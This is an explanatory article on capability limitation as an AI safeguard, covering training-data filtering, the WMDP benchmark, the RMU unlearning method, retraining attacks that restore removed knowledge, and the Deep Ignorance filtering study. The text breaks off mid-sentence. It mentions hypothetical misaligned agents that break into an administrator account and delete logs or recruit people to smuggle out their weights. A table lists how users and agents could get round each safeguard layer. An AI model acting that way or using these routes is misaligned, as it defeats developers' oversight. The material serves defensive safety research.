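# Limiting what AI systems can do as a safeguard against both misuse and misaligned agents

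## What capability limitation is and why it might work against two threats

Capability limitation is a family of AI safety measures that leave a system unable, or less able, to do something dangerous, whoever wants it done. A developer can delete certain virology papers from a model's training data, alter a finished model to remove its knowledge of nerve agents, sell its most capable system only to vetted customers, or run a software agent on a machine with no internet connection. With refusal, the more familiar safeguard, the system could still help, but the developer trains it to decline.

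Much of the interest in capability limitation comes from the hope that it could protect against two different threats. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes them by who the adversary is. In *misuse*, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In *misalignment*, it is the AI system itself, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The most important case here is the misaligned agent, which acts on its own over many steps and pursues aims that neither its developer nor its user gave it. For example, an agent told to speed up a company's database might break into an administrator's account because that is the quickest way to get a good result, then delete the record of the break-in.

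Shah and colleagues treat misuse and misalignment separately because they think stopping bad people and stopping bad AI systems take different methods. They propose vetting users and watching for dangerous requests to prevent misuse. For misalignment, they propose better supervision during training and, if that fails, treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, as a bank treats an employee with access to the vault.

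### Intent, capability and opportunity

Deliberate harm requires intent, capability and opportunity. The intent belongs to a person in misuse and to the AI system in misalignment. A user needs access to the model and usually some equipment, while an agent needs tools, passwords and a network. In both cases, though, much of the capability is in the model. A developer can therefore limit what the model is able to do even if they cannot tell a vaccine researcher from a poisoner, or tell whether an agent has picked up unintended aims in training.

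Limiting what an AI system can do is attractive because intent is hard to judge, and a limit doesn't require the developer to determine whether the user or the model has bad intent. A student and a professional criminal can type the same question, and a model that conceals its aims may pass every test of good behaviour.

One gap in the argument is that part of the capability may come from outside the model, since users own textbooks and agents can search the web. The argument also covers less of misalignment than it first seems to. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny although the system knows they are wrong. Developers cannot filter out this ability, because the skill of arguing persuasively for a wrong answer is hard to separate from the skill of arguing for a right one. Capability limitation is useful where the harm requires a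 narrow, separable skill, such as culturing a pathogen or breaking into a computer.

### Why refusal is a different kind of safeguard

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, its *weights*. *Pretraining* sets the weights by having the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and, after every batch, adjusting them in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The model learns facts through this process, without anyone writing them in, so one that becomes good at predicting chemistry textbooks also learns a good deal of chemistry. *Fine-tuning* continues the adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as helpful answers to ordinary questions and polite refusals of dangerous ones. The developer then freezes the weights. Information the model reads while working, in a prompt, a file or a search result,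 is its *in-context knowledge*, which shapes its answers but does not change the weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as *open weights*, which anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune further.

Refusal training is fine-tuning of this sort. It changes how the model uses its knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, acknowledges in a 2025 report on its members' safeguards that people who can fine-tune a model can undo its safety training, sometimes with only a few dozen examples. Users without that access try *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a forbidden request until the model complies. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on the Deep Ignorance filtering experiments, argues that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be much help if it never learned the dangerous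 material.

Refusals have a more basic weakness against a misaligned agent, because they depend on the model's cooperation. If training has left the model with aims that its developer did not intend, its readiness to refuse may also be faulty, in which case the developer cannot rely on refusals to contain the problem.

Some researchers still think ignorance is the wrong goal. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that a model serving a *dual-use* field, one whose knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses, must refuse hazardous questions while answering closely related benign ones, and that it distinguishes them more precisely the more it knows about the hazardous subject. The method keeps dangerous material in the training data but tags it with a special marker. In ordinary use the marker is absent, and the model defaults to refusing hazardous requests. This may well be the better choice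 for a developer who keeps the weights secure and trusts the model's aims. But the model still has the dangerous knowledge, which a misaligned agent or someone who stole the weights could try to use.

### Where the measures act

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available measures into three layers that follow a model's development from raw text to finished product.

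The earliest layer is the *training data*. A developer can filter documents on a dangerous subject out of a large collection, build a smaller collection around the abilities it wants, or generate synthetic text to its specifications. Filtering is a simple idea but hard to do, because the developer has to find nearly all of the documents that give rise to an ability, and researchers have no reliable general way to trace an ability back to particular documents. If the ability turns up anyway, the developer has to correct the data and pay to train the model again.

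Developers can also limit capabilities by changing a model's weights, usually by further training a model that has already learned the dangerous material. *Unlearning* uses a set of examples to forget and a set to retain, and alters the weights so that the model performs badly on the first set but still performs well on the second. Unlike filtering, it can work from a sample of the dangerous material and doesn't need a complete inventory. *Adversarial training* adds a simulated attacker that repeatedly tries to restore the ability while the defender adjusts the weights to prevent it. This takes a lot of computation, and Siddiqui and colleagues note that the protection often fails against attacks that the simulation did not include, even ones that differ only in minor settings.

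The last layer is the *deployed system*, meaning the ordinary software around the model. Separate programs called *safety classifiers* can block dangerous inputs and outputs. Monitors can read the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. Rules can limit which tools the model may use. One strict form is *information-flow control*, in which the software labels each piece of information by how far it is trusted, tracks the labels through to the model's output, and withholds a sensitive tool, such as access to a bank account, when untrusted material has influenced the request. Because conventional code enforces such a rule, it can sometimes offer a guarantee, which a probabilistic classifier cannot. Publishing the model's weights removes the whole layer, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the surrounding software.

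Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that no single layer of protection is enough. For open-weight models, they put the most trust in controlling the training data. They think system-level measures suit cases where a capable model reassembles a dangerous procedure from harmless facts that no filter would have caught.

One broad definition of capability limitation includes refusal training and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. The Frontier Model Forum uses a narrower definition, under which capability limitation alters the training process or the weights so that a model "cannot assist with harmful actions when prompted by humans or autonomously pursue harmful objectives". This definition covers both misuse and misaligned agents. The Forum classifies vetted access and restricted tools separately, as access control. For the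 argument from intent, capability and opportunity, these labels matter less than whether a measure still works when the model does not cooperate. Deleting documents from the training data and unplugging the network cable still work in that case, but refusal training does not.

### Removal and suppression

There is an important distinction between *removal*, which takes knowledge out of the model's weights, and *suppression*, which leaves it there but stops it from showing. Siddiqui and colleagues class most fine-tuning on demonstrations or preferences as suppression, along with *activation steering*, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing the weights. Filtering and unlearning are meant to achieve removal, but it looks doubtful that unlearning does, because researchers have repeatedly found traces of the supposedly forgotten material that later training brings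 back.

A model that has lost knowledge and a model that has it but doesn't use it will both answer exam questions wrongly. One way to tell them apart is to take a set of facts that the model should have lost and that are unrelated to one another, then retrain the model on some of them. If the knowledge is gone, the model should do no better on the rest. If its score on the rest jumps, the knowledge was still there and the retraining only got the model to use it. Siddiqui and colleagues regard certifying that an ability is absent, and not just hidden, as an open problem.

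Suppression trains a model not to use knowledge it still has. This may stop casual users, who don't have the weights and are unlikely to try for long, but it only delays someone who has the weights. Its value against a misaligned agent is hard to predict, because an agent pursuing its own aims may use the knowledge when doing so serves them.

### Should this be separate from alignment?

*Alignment* is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behavior match what people want. Most developers use the same round of fine-tuning to align a system and to restrict its dangerous abilities. Siddiqui and colleagues want the two kept separate. They consider alignment soft and dependent on context, since the same explanation may be proper in a classroom and criminal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. They think capability control should set limits that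 hold in every context. For example, they would have a system withhold detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal from everyone.

Proponents of capability limitation answer two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would not need such limits. They reply that any model that responds to context can be deceived about that context, so a hard limit is still worth having as a backstop. The second is that knowledge inside a large model is too entangled to remove one dangerous part cleanly. They accept this difficulty and settle for making the ability harder to recover for the great majority of attackers, who have limited resources. That goal is reasonable for misuse, but less obviously so for an agent, which may be able to make a thousand extra attempts with little effort.

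They also conjecture that most of the performance models lose in safety training comes from restricting their abilities rather than from alignment proper. Their evidence, that models often refuse harmless requests, is only suggestive. If the conjecture is right, it is a reason to account for the two separately and to expect hard limits to reduce performance.

### Where the idea came from

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave an early systematic treatment of capability limitation. It divides the ways of keeping a very intelligent machine safe into *motivation selection*, which gives the machine acceptable aims, and *capability control*, which restricts what it can do. One form of capability control is *stunting*, which means giving the machine slow hardware, little memory, or a narrow range of data. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter that year for the Institute for Ethics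 and Emerging Technologies, describes Bostrom's dilemma that too much stunting leaves just another piece of dumb software, while a machine that is stunted too little finds a way around its limits. Limiting the data is also difficult because a powerful enough mind might infer a great deal from a supposedly narrow set of facts, such as facts about peptide chemistry.

Bostrom was concerned with a machine far more intelligent than humans, and his dilemma treats capability more or less as a single quantity. Present-day models have many abilities at very different levels, so a developer can try to lower one and leave the others alone. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, already included a discussion question about whether such unevenness makes stunting easier. The guide also raises a strategic worry that has held up better than most, that stunting only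 delays the problem and a careful developer's limited system may lose out to a careless rival's unlimited one. It responds that a limited system might still be useful enough to help people reach a safer position.

By 2023 the proposals had become concrete. In a forum post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, ShayBenMoshe, a mathematician with a background in cybersecurity research, argued that developers should leave offensive cybersecurity and the more dangerous parts of biology out of pretraining. The post claimed that this would lower both risks. A malicious user would have to train a strong model from scratch, or obtain the weights of an existing one and teach it the missing material, both of which take money and skill. A misaligned model would lack the knowledge that many takeover scenarios assume. The post also argued that little would be lost, because the excluded knowledge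 is narrow and self-contained, and the few professionals who need it could train specialised models. The Frontier Model Forum's later report is much more pessimistic about the loss, holding that removing all dual-use material would severely damage a model's usefulness in medicine, science and defensive security.

The claim about misaligned models depended on timing. A model could recover knowledge excluded from its training data by looking it up, which takes an agent that learns well from what it reads, or by reinventing it. ShayBenMoshe expected both abilities to arrive after models would otherwise become dangerous, so excluding the knowledge would give safety researchers more time. The prediction about looking knowledge up has held up poorly. Agents that search the web and run code are now ordinary products, and filtering the training data does much less against an agent that can fetch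 what was removed. The prediction about reinvention looks more reliable, at least for knowledge that people gained through years of laboratory work and could not have reasoned their way to.

AI alignment researchers have argued that a model used in a high-stakes setting should have only the knowledge and abilities its job requires, an approach they call *scoping*. Scoping can be active, when the developer removes specific dangerous abilities, or passive, when the model loses whatever abilities its job doesn't use. Passive scoping has an advantage over a blacklist because it might also protect against dangers nobody has thought of, including hidden flaws that testing hasn't revealed. But it is harder to achieve, because large pretrained models tend to keep abilities that later training doesn't exercise. Proponents say a successfully scoped model should still lack the removed knowledge when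 users try to jailbreak it, after modest retraining, and even when someone gives it the relevant papers to read.

### Two opponents with different means

A measure that denies something to both malicious users and misaligned agents rarely denies them the same thing. A malicious user may have the model's weights, because the developer published them or someone stole them, and can then retrain the model and give it any documents, within the limits of their skill, money and equipment. An agent usually cannot retrain itself because it cannot change its own weights, though an agent working inside an AI company may be an exception if its job includes training models. An agent may, however, be able to search the web, run code and try something hundreds of times. It may also have passwords that no outside customer would receive.

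| Where the measure acts | How a malicious user might get round it | How a misaligned agent might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supply the missing documents, or retrain published weights on them | Look the material up, or work it out |
| Weights | Retrain published weights until suppressed knowledge returns | Draw on knowledge that the developer has only suppressed |
| Deployed system | Run published weights without the safeguards, or look for requests that they miss | Find a gap in the limits on its tools, or persuade a person to open one |

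The two threats can also combine. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. Each then supplies what the other lacks, so a limit designed for only one of them may fail.

A measure that helps against one threat can also worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that several leading alignment techniques plausibly make misuse more likely. They reason that an AI system that does not reliably do what people want is of little use for a complicated crime. RLHF makes a model more helpful and more honest, which also helps users with bad aims. Training for harmlessness counters this, but anyone able to fine-tune the model can easily reverse it. They find the same pattern in *representation engineering*, which inserts chosen concepts into a model's internal signals and so gives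 whoever controls it more precise influence over the model's behaviour.

They mainly discuss hypothetical AI that outdoes people at virtually every intellectual task, and they call their conclusion speculative. They also allow exceptions, such as research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs and has no such direct path to misuse. They think the same is true of many governance measures, such as outside risk assessment before release or liability for harm. They call measures that lower one risk without raising the other "uniform improvements". A capability limit looks like a natural technical candidate, since a model that knows nothing about enhancing pathogens is poorly equipped to do so, whether for a user or for its own ends.

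Capability limitation is a difficult choice because it can also block legitimate uses. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which interventions earlier in the chain that leads to harm tend to block more legitimate use. They would accept blunt limits where the possible harm is severe and other measures are not enough on their own. Safety work is one of the legitimate uses that could suffer. Shah and colleagues expect people to need AI help in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, and a monitor with no knowledge of hacking would struggle to notice an agent that hacks. Siddiqui and colleagues cite work suggesting that a model trained without any undesirable material can be harder to control later, because its internal representation of that material is less developed.

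For any particular measure, then, there are three things to find out:

- **What does it deny a malicious user?** The answer depends on whether he has the weights, how much retraining it takes to restore the ability, and whether he can simply supply the missing documents.
- **What does it deny a misaligned agent?** Here it matters whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed, and what the agent can look up, work out or reach with its tools.
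- **What does it cost alignment research and oversight?** The people who study dangerous behaviour, and the AI systems that watch for it, may need the very ability that the measure takes away.

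## Unlearning weapons-related knowledge: the WMDP benchmark and RMU

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that already has it, so developers need to measure how much the model knows before and after. Until 2024 most researchers had few ways to do this, because governments and AI companies kept their tests of hazardous knowledge private. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released a public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). They also introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), and evaluated it on WMDP. Both are still standard points of comparison in 2026, mostly in papers that try to improve on RMU or break it.

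### How the benchmark works

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000. They started with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attacker would proceed, and asked what the attacker would need to know at each step. In a cyberattack, for example, the attacker scouts a target, finds a weakness, exploits it and then keeps control of the machine. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

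WMDP measures dangerous knowledge by *proxy* because a public test can't contain the most dangerous material. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. General knowledge, such as what ransomware is, should remain in the model. Directly dangerous knowledge, such as a recipe for smallpox, should not appear in any published test. WMDP draws on the level between them, which includes expert virology and other subjects that an attacker would have to master first. They assume that a model without this middle level will also lack the directly dangerous knowledge.

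The writers dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers then helped check the set against US export-control rules. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to TIME, and the set later shrank to its present size.

The screening also made it possible to check the proxy. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish, and tested one model on them before and after unlearning. Both times, its accuracy on the withheld questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones. This is decent evidence that accuracy on the public questions tracks knowledge of more dangerous facts, though it comes from one small model and the withheld questions have the same quiz format.

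Each question has four options and one right answer, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25 percent. The scoring program takes whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable, which means that a model can't lower its score by declining to answer. If a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

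By this estimate, a model that scores 64 percent can answer about half of the questions without guessing, and one that scores 31 percent can answer about 8 percent. The estimate is rough because real models can often rule out an option or two, but it shows why the target for unlearning is 25 percent rather than zero. A score far below 25 percent would be a bad sign, since a model can reliably avoid the right answers only if it can still partly identify them.

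### How RMU works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every *token* (a word or piece of a word). These numbers, called *activations*, are the input to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations when it reads dangerous text and to keep them unchanged otherwise.

Li and colleagues used the biomedical papers behind the WMDP biology questions as the forget set for biology, and passages from the code-hosting site GitHub for cybersecurity. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU never trains on the WMDP questions, so a lower score means that unlearning the documents also made the model worse at answering questions about their subject.

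Training minimises a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model is from what the trainer wants. RMU's loss has two parts. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Here $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, $t$ is a token in it and $L_f$ is the number of tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the token's activations at one chosen layer, $\ell$, of the model being trained. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction with as many entries as the activations, drawn once, scaled to length 1 and then kept fixed. The target is $c\mathbf{u}$, where the constant $c$ sets how far along that direction it lies. The double bars with the two 2s give the squared distance between the activations and the target, which is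 the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The sum and the division by $L_f$ average this over the passage, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over passages. The loss is small when the activations for every token of dangerous text, whatever its topic, are close to this same meaningless target.

The retain loss has the same form, with a different target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert_2^2\right].$$

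$M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ stands for the activations of an untouched copy of the original model, and $x_r$, $D_{\text{retain}}$ and $L_r$ are the passage, collection and token count for ordinary text. This loss grows as the model's handling of Wikipedia drifts from what it was. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the price of drift. Li and colleagues used values between 350 and 1,600. The weight has to be large because the two copies are identical when training starts, so the retain loss begins at zero and small departures would otherwise cost almost nothing.

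RMU computes the loss at a single early layer, the 7th in the smallest model Li and colleagues tested, and changes only that layer and the two before it. A few hundred updates are enough. The later layers then receive activations too large and scrambled to process. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered the activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the activations and hardly at all on their direction, so they replaced the novice target with a random vector.

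### What RMU removed

The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU for three open-weight models. MMLU is an exam covering more than fifty subjects, of which virology and computer security are closest to the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
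| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

These models are far weaker than those of 2026, so the pattern of results is more useful now than the exact figures. RMU brought the WMDP scores close to chance and lowered scores on the broad exam by one or two points, a much better result than those of the three older methods Li and colleagues tested. But the broad average hides a large loss in virology, where two of the models fell to about chance on an ordinary exam that a medical student would expect to pass. Zephyr-7B's college biology score fell only from 68 to 63 percent, so the damage is concentrated in the subjects closest to the dangerous one.

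Part of the reason is that the retain set consists of Wikipedia articles, which give RMU little guidance on which virology to keep. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers for that purpose, but RMU worked better without them, because training on text so close to the forget set retaught the model some of the unwanted material. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because, according to TIME, dangerous chemistry is more entangled with the general subject and could do less damage.

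Two tests suggested that RMU had removed the knowledge. Li and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple program that predicts the right answer from the model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. But the search covered only two prompts, and a probe can only detect knowledge that reaches the activations. Because RMU changes just three layers, Li and colleagues acknowledged that it perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

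### How easily the knowledge returns

*The WMDP Benchmark* reports in an appendix that fine-tuning an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set restored its WMDP cyber score, and concludes that RMU does not reduce the risk from open-weight models. It argues that a company that keeps its weights private can still apply unlearning just before giving customers access. The fine-tuning text contained the removed material, so the model might have learned it again rather than recovered knowledge that RMU had left in place.

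Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish relearning information from recovering information still in the weights. By their strict standard, unlearning removes information about, for example, whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949 only if the unlearned weights would have been the same had the other answer been true. Formally, this requires $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$, where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the original weights, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

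Nobody can compute that directly for a large model, so they used the retraining test on unrelated facts that Siddiqui and colleagues also recommend. They first removed overlapping questions from WMDP, because relearning one of an overlapping pair would also teach the model the other. They then split the remaining questions into five groups, retrained the unlearned model on four, and tested it on the fifth. For every method they tried, including RMU, the model recovered at least 88 percent of its original accuracy, as long as unlearning had left its other abilities mostly intact. The facts in the fifth group had therefore remained in the weights after unlearning.

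*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) also found that brief further training on general web text brought biology scores back to about their original level. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) tested written answers instead of multiple-choice ones. The unlearned model's answers were uninformative, but after light retraining they scored about as well as the original model's, so the recovery isn't limited to multiple-choice tests. Łucki and colleagues, whose evaluation the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) treats as the most thorough of its kind, found that training on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject restored most of what RMU had suppressed. Those examples could not have taught the model the subject, which suggests that the knowledge was still there.

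*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. RMU lowered the model's WMDP biology score from 70 percent to 26. The best attack that only changed the prompt raised it to 34, and the best attack that altered the model itself raised it to 57, recovering about 70 percent of the loss. Some methods, such as ELM, resisted attack less well. ELM scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means perfect forgetting with no loss of other abilities, yet its biology score returned to 71 percent. Only TAR held the score below 40 percent, and it damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently. Some attacks retrained the model on biology papers, so part of the recovery could be new learning, but sixteen steps of retraining were enough to undo the leading methods.

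This is unsurprising given RMU's design. When dangerous text appears, RMU fills a few early layers with noise but leaves most of the network that stores facts untouched. Removing the noise is much easier than teaching the model a subject. Filtering the pretraining data looks more durable.

### Where unlearning stands in 2025 and 2026

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) take these failures as a reason to expect less of unlearning. They think it is best suited to privacy law, which requires deleting identifiable records about a person. For controlling what a model can do, they argue, it can only be one component among several. They find that some methods resist retraining, but only by requiring much more computation or substantially reducing stability or ordinary performance.

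Results have improved since 2024 but are still hard to rely on. The 2026 survey reports that one newer method matches the resistance of TAR without its heavy computation, partly by steering training towards weights where small changes have little effect. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) finds that a standard unlearning method is still highly vulnerable to retraining, and claims that its own defence prevents the recovery. The evidence for that claim comes from tests on Zephyr-7B, using retraining that the defenders chose themselves. Defences in this field have often failed against the next attack, so this one needs testing by people trying to break it.

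*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) measures resistance more sensibly, by counting the training steps an attacker needs to bring a model's WMDP biology score back up. The test stops when the score reaches 60 percent. The experiments suggest that combining defences increases the number of steps needed.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that beats RMU at removing hazardous knowledge in both biology and cybersecurity while scoring slightly higher on MMLU, but it still finds a clear trade-off between removing that knowledge and keeping the rest.

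Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, suspect that the usual tests understate this side effect because they measure forgetting on one subject and usefulness on others. They built 2,583 pairs of texts, each putting the same concept, such as social engineering, to a harmful and a benign use. Their main measure is the model's helpfulness on the benign questions minus its harmfulness on the harmful ones. All four methods, including RMU, scored well below a model that had never trained on the harmful texts. Reversing the training on the harmful examples made the smallest model mostly forget the concept. Its overlap with the harmful examples fell from 0.63 to 0.11, but its overlap with the benign ones also fell, from 0.67 to 0.18, even though the method trained the model to keep them. Kale and Harris taught their models the texts by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger warn that models forget such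 recently learned material differently from what they learned in pretraining, so the result may not carry over exactly to pretrained knowledge.

### Why a low score proves little about an agent

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) shows that a model can score near chance while its weights still hold the knowledge being tested. Its method leaves the weights unchanged and redirects activations while the model runs. This lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the cyber questions from 43 to 26 percent, lower than RMU had achieved, with less than a point lost on MMLU. Anyone running the model without the redirection would get the knowledge back immediately.

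Even a score that reflected true ignorance would be weak evidence of what an agent can accomplish over many steps. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions, which the model answers without tools or a chance to learn from its mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. TIME made the same point about GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which scored 82 percent on the biology questions although research at the time suggested that it helped would-be attackers no more than the internet did.

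*The WMDP Benchmark* places more confidence in low scores than in high ones, because a model that lacks the knowledge can't help much. That is reasonable for a chatbot answering from memory, but an agent can look up missing facts and try again when something fails. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 95 percent of the time. If a single mistake ruins the task, it succeeds about 36 percent of the time, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. If it can notice a failure and retry each step once, it succeeds about 95 percent of the time. The agent knows no more in the second case. It succeeds more often because it can catch errors, an ability that a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) moves unlearning tests, including WMDP, into longer conversations, which is closer to real use but still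 well short of testing an agent with tools.

A model may also rebuild what unlearning removed. Barez and colleagues distinguish *knowledge*, meaning particular facts and patterns, from *capability*, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. A developer can target a fact, but a capability is spread across the network and often draws on harmless knowledge. They give the example of a model that reconstructs a security exploit from basic programming concepts. The better an unlearning method preserves general ability, the more of this harmless knowledge remains for the model to combine.

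How well unlearning prevents an agent from working out the removed knowledge again probably depends on the field. An agent can reason about software from its code and quickly check its work by running tests, whereas biology relies on laboratory results that are hard to obtain. Unlearning should therefore hold up better in biology than in cybersecurity. This is a drawback because agents do much of their work on computers.

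### What it denies users and agents

RMU only slightly delays a malicious user who has the model's weights, so a developer who releases an unlearned model's weights should assume that a competent attacker will have the original abilities. A user who can only send prompts to a company's server can do much less. Che and colleagues' figures suggest that good prompts recover some of the knowledge, eight points in RMU's case, but far less than retraining does. If the company also sells fine-tuning, it has to apply unlearning after each customer's training, as Li and colleagues propose, or the customer can undo the unlearning.

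A misaligned agent that can't change its own weights is closer to a user who can only prompt the model than to one who can retrain it. Against such an agent, unlearning has an advantage over refusal, despite its poor record against retraining. The agent could decide to stop refusing, but if its early layers turn virology into noise, it can't simply choose to think clearly about virology, even if the facts are still somewhere in its weights. RMU also acts on text as the model reads it, so it might hamper an agent that fetches a dangerous paper from the web, though it is uncertain whether the effect survives unfamiliar wording. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* found that simple prompting techniques could get past the noise, and an agent that breaks a forbidden problem into harmless-looking parts might do the same by accident.

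This advantage disappears if the agent's job is to train models. A training run of sixteen steps or ten examples would be hard to distinguish from its ordinary work, so unlearning protects against such an agent only as well as the company controls which weights it can access.

The losses in virology and computer security make an unlearned model less useful for oversight. Barez and colleagues warn that removing detailed knowledge of security flaws can leave a model unable to recognise similar flaws in new settings. Yi-34B's accuracy on ordinary computer security fell from 84 to 46 percent, which suggests how large that loss could be. A company that removes hacking knowledge from its agents should not use the same weights to monitor them. Because unlearning starts from a finished model, the developer still has the original and can use it for monitoring and research.

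## Filtering biology out of the training data: the Deep Ignorance models

Light retraining has repeatedly restored knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove, probably because the knowledge never left the weights. If a developer deletes the dangerous documents before pretraining, there should be nothing to restore. Testing this is expensive because every comparison requires training a new model from scratch. By 2025 several AI companies had said that they filtered their training data for safety, but none had published how they did it, how much they deleted or what difference it made.

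O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published such a comparison in *Deep Ignorance*. The group came from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and releases open models. They trained a series of models that differed in which documents a filter had removed from the training data, then tried hard to restore the missing knowledge. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, published the paper in 2026.

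### How the filter works

The web collection used for pretraining held about 410 million documents. Running a capable language model on all of them would have cost too much, so the researchers first searched for telltale words and then ran a small classifier only on the documents the search flagged.

The researchers built the blocklist from the biomedical papers behind the WMDP biology questions. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, processed 15,231 of these papers and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, it checked that each term, taken alone, was related to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that appeared mostly in harmless biology papers, which left 6,178 on the list. Documents containing two or more of these terms went on to the classifier. The rest, about 92 percent of the pretraining documents, stayed in the training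 data without further checks.

The blocklist flagged 98 percent of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The false positives aren't surprising, because its terms include "bioinformatics" and the name of a common laboratory enzyme.

The classifier can keep some of the harmless documents in the training data. It is a version of ModernBERT, a small language model suited to labelling text, fine-tuned on about 198,000 examples. The expert-labelled hazardous examples were all scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same facts in a lecture or a magazine. The researchers therefore had another model rewrite each paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. The pipeline deletes a document if the classifier puts the chance that any part of it is hazardous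 above about 1 percent, so it still deletes many documents on weak evidence.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies getting good labels at this scale as the critical difficulty for the approach. Deleting an entire document because of a few words is also crude, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead.

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the web collection. The last 50 billion formed an *annealing* phase on richer material, half of it more web text and the rest mainly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, and questions with answers.

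O'Brien and colleagues mostly compare two filters. The *strong filter* deletes everything the blocklist catches, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. The *weak filter* treats the pretraining documents the same way but adds the classifier for annealing, where it deleted 4.96 percent of the documents. The filtered models trained on their remaining documents slightly more than once, so that every model saw the same number of tokens.

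Filtering added very little to the bill. Researchers count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Training one model took about

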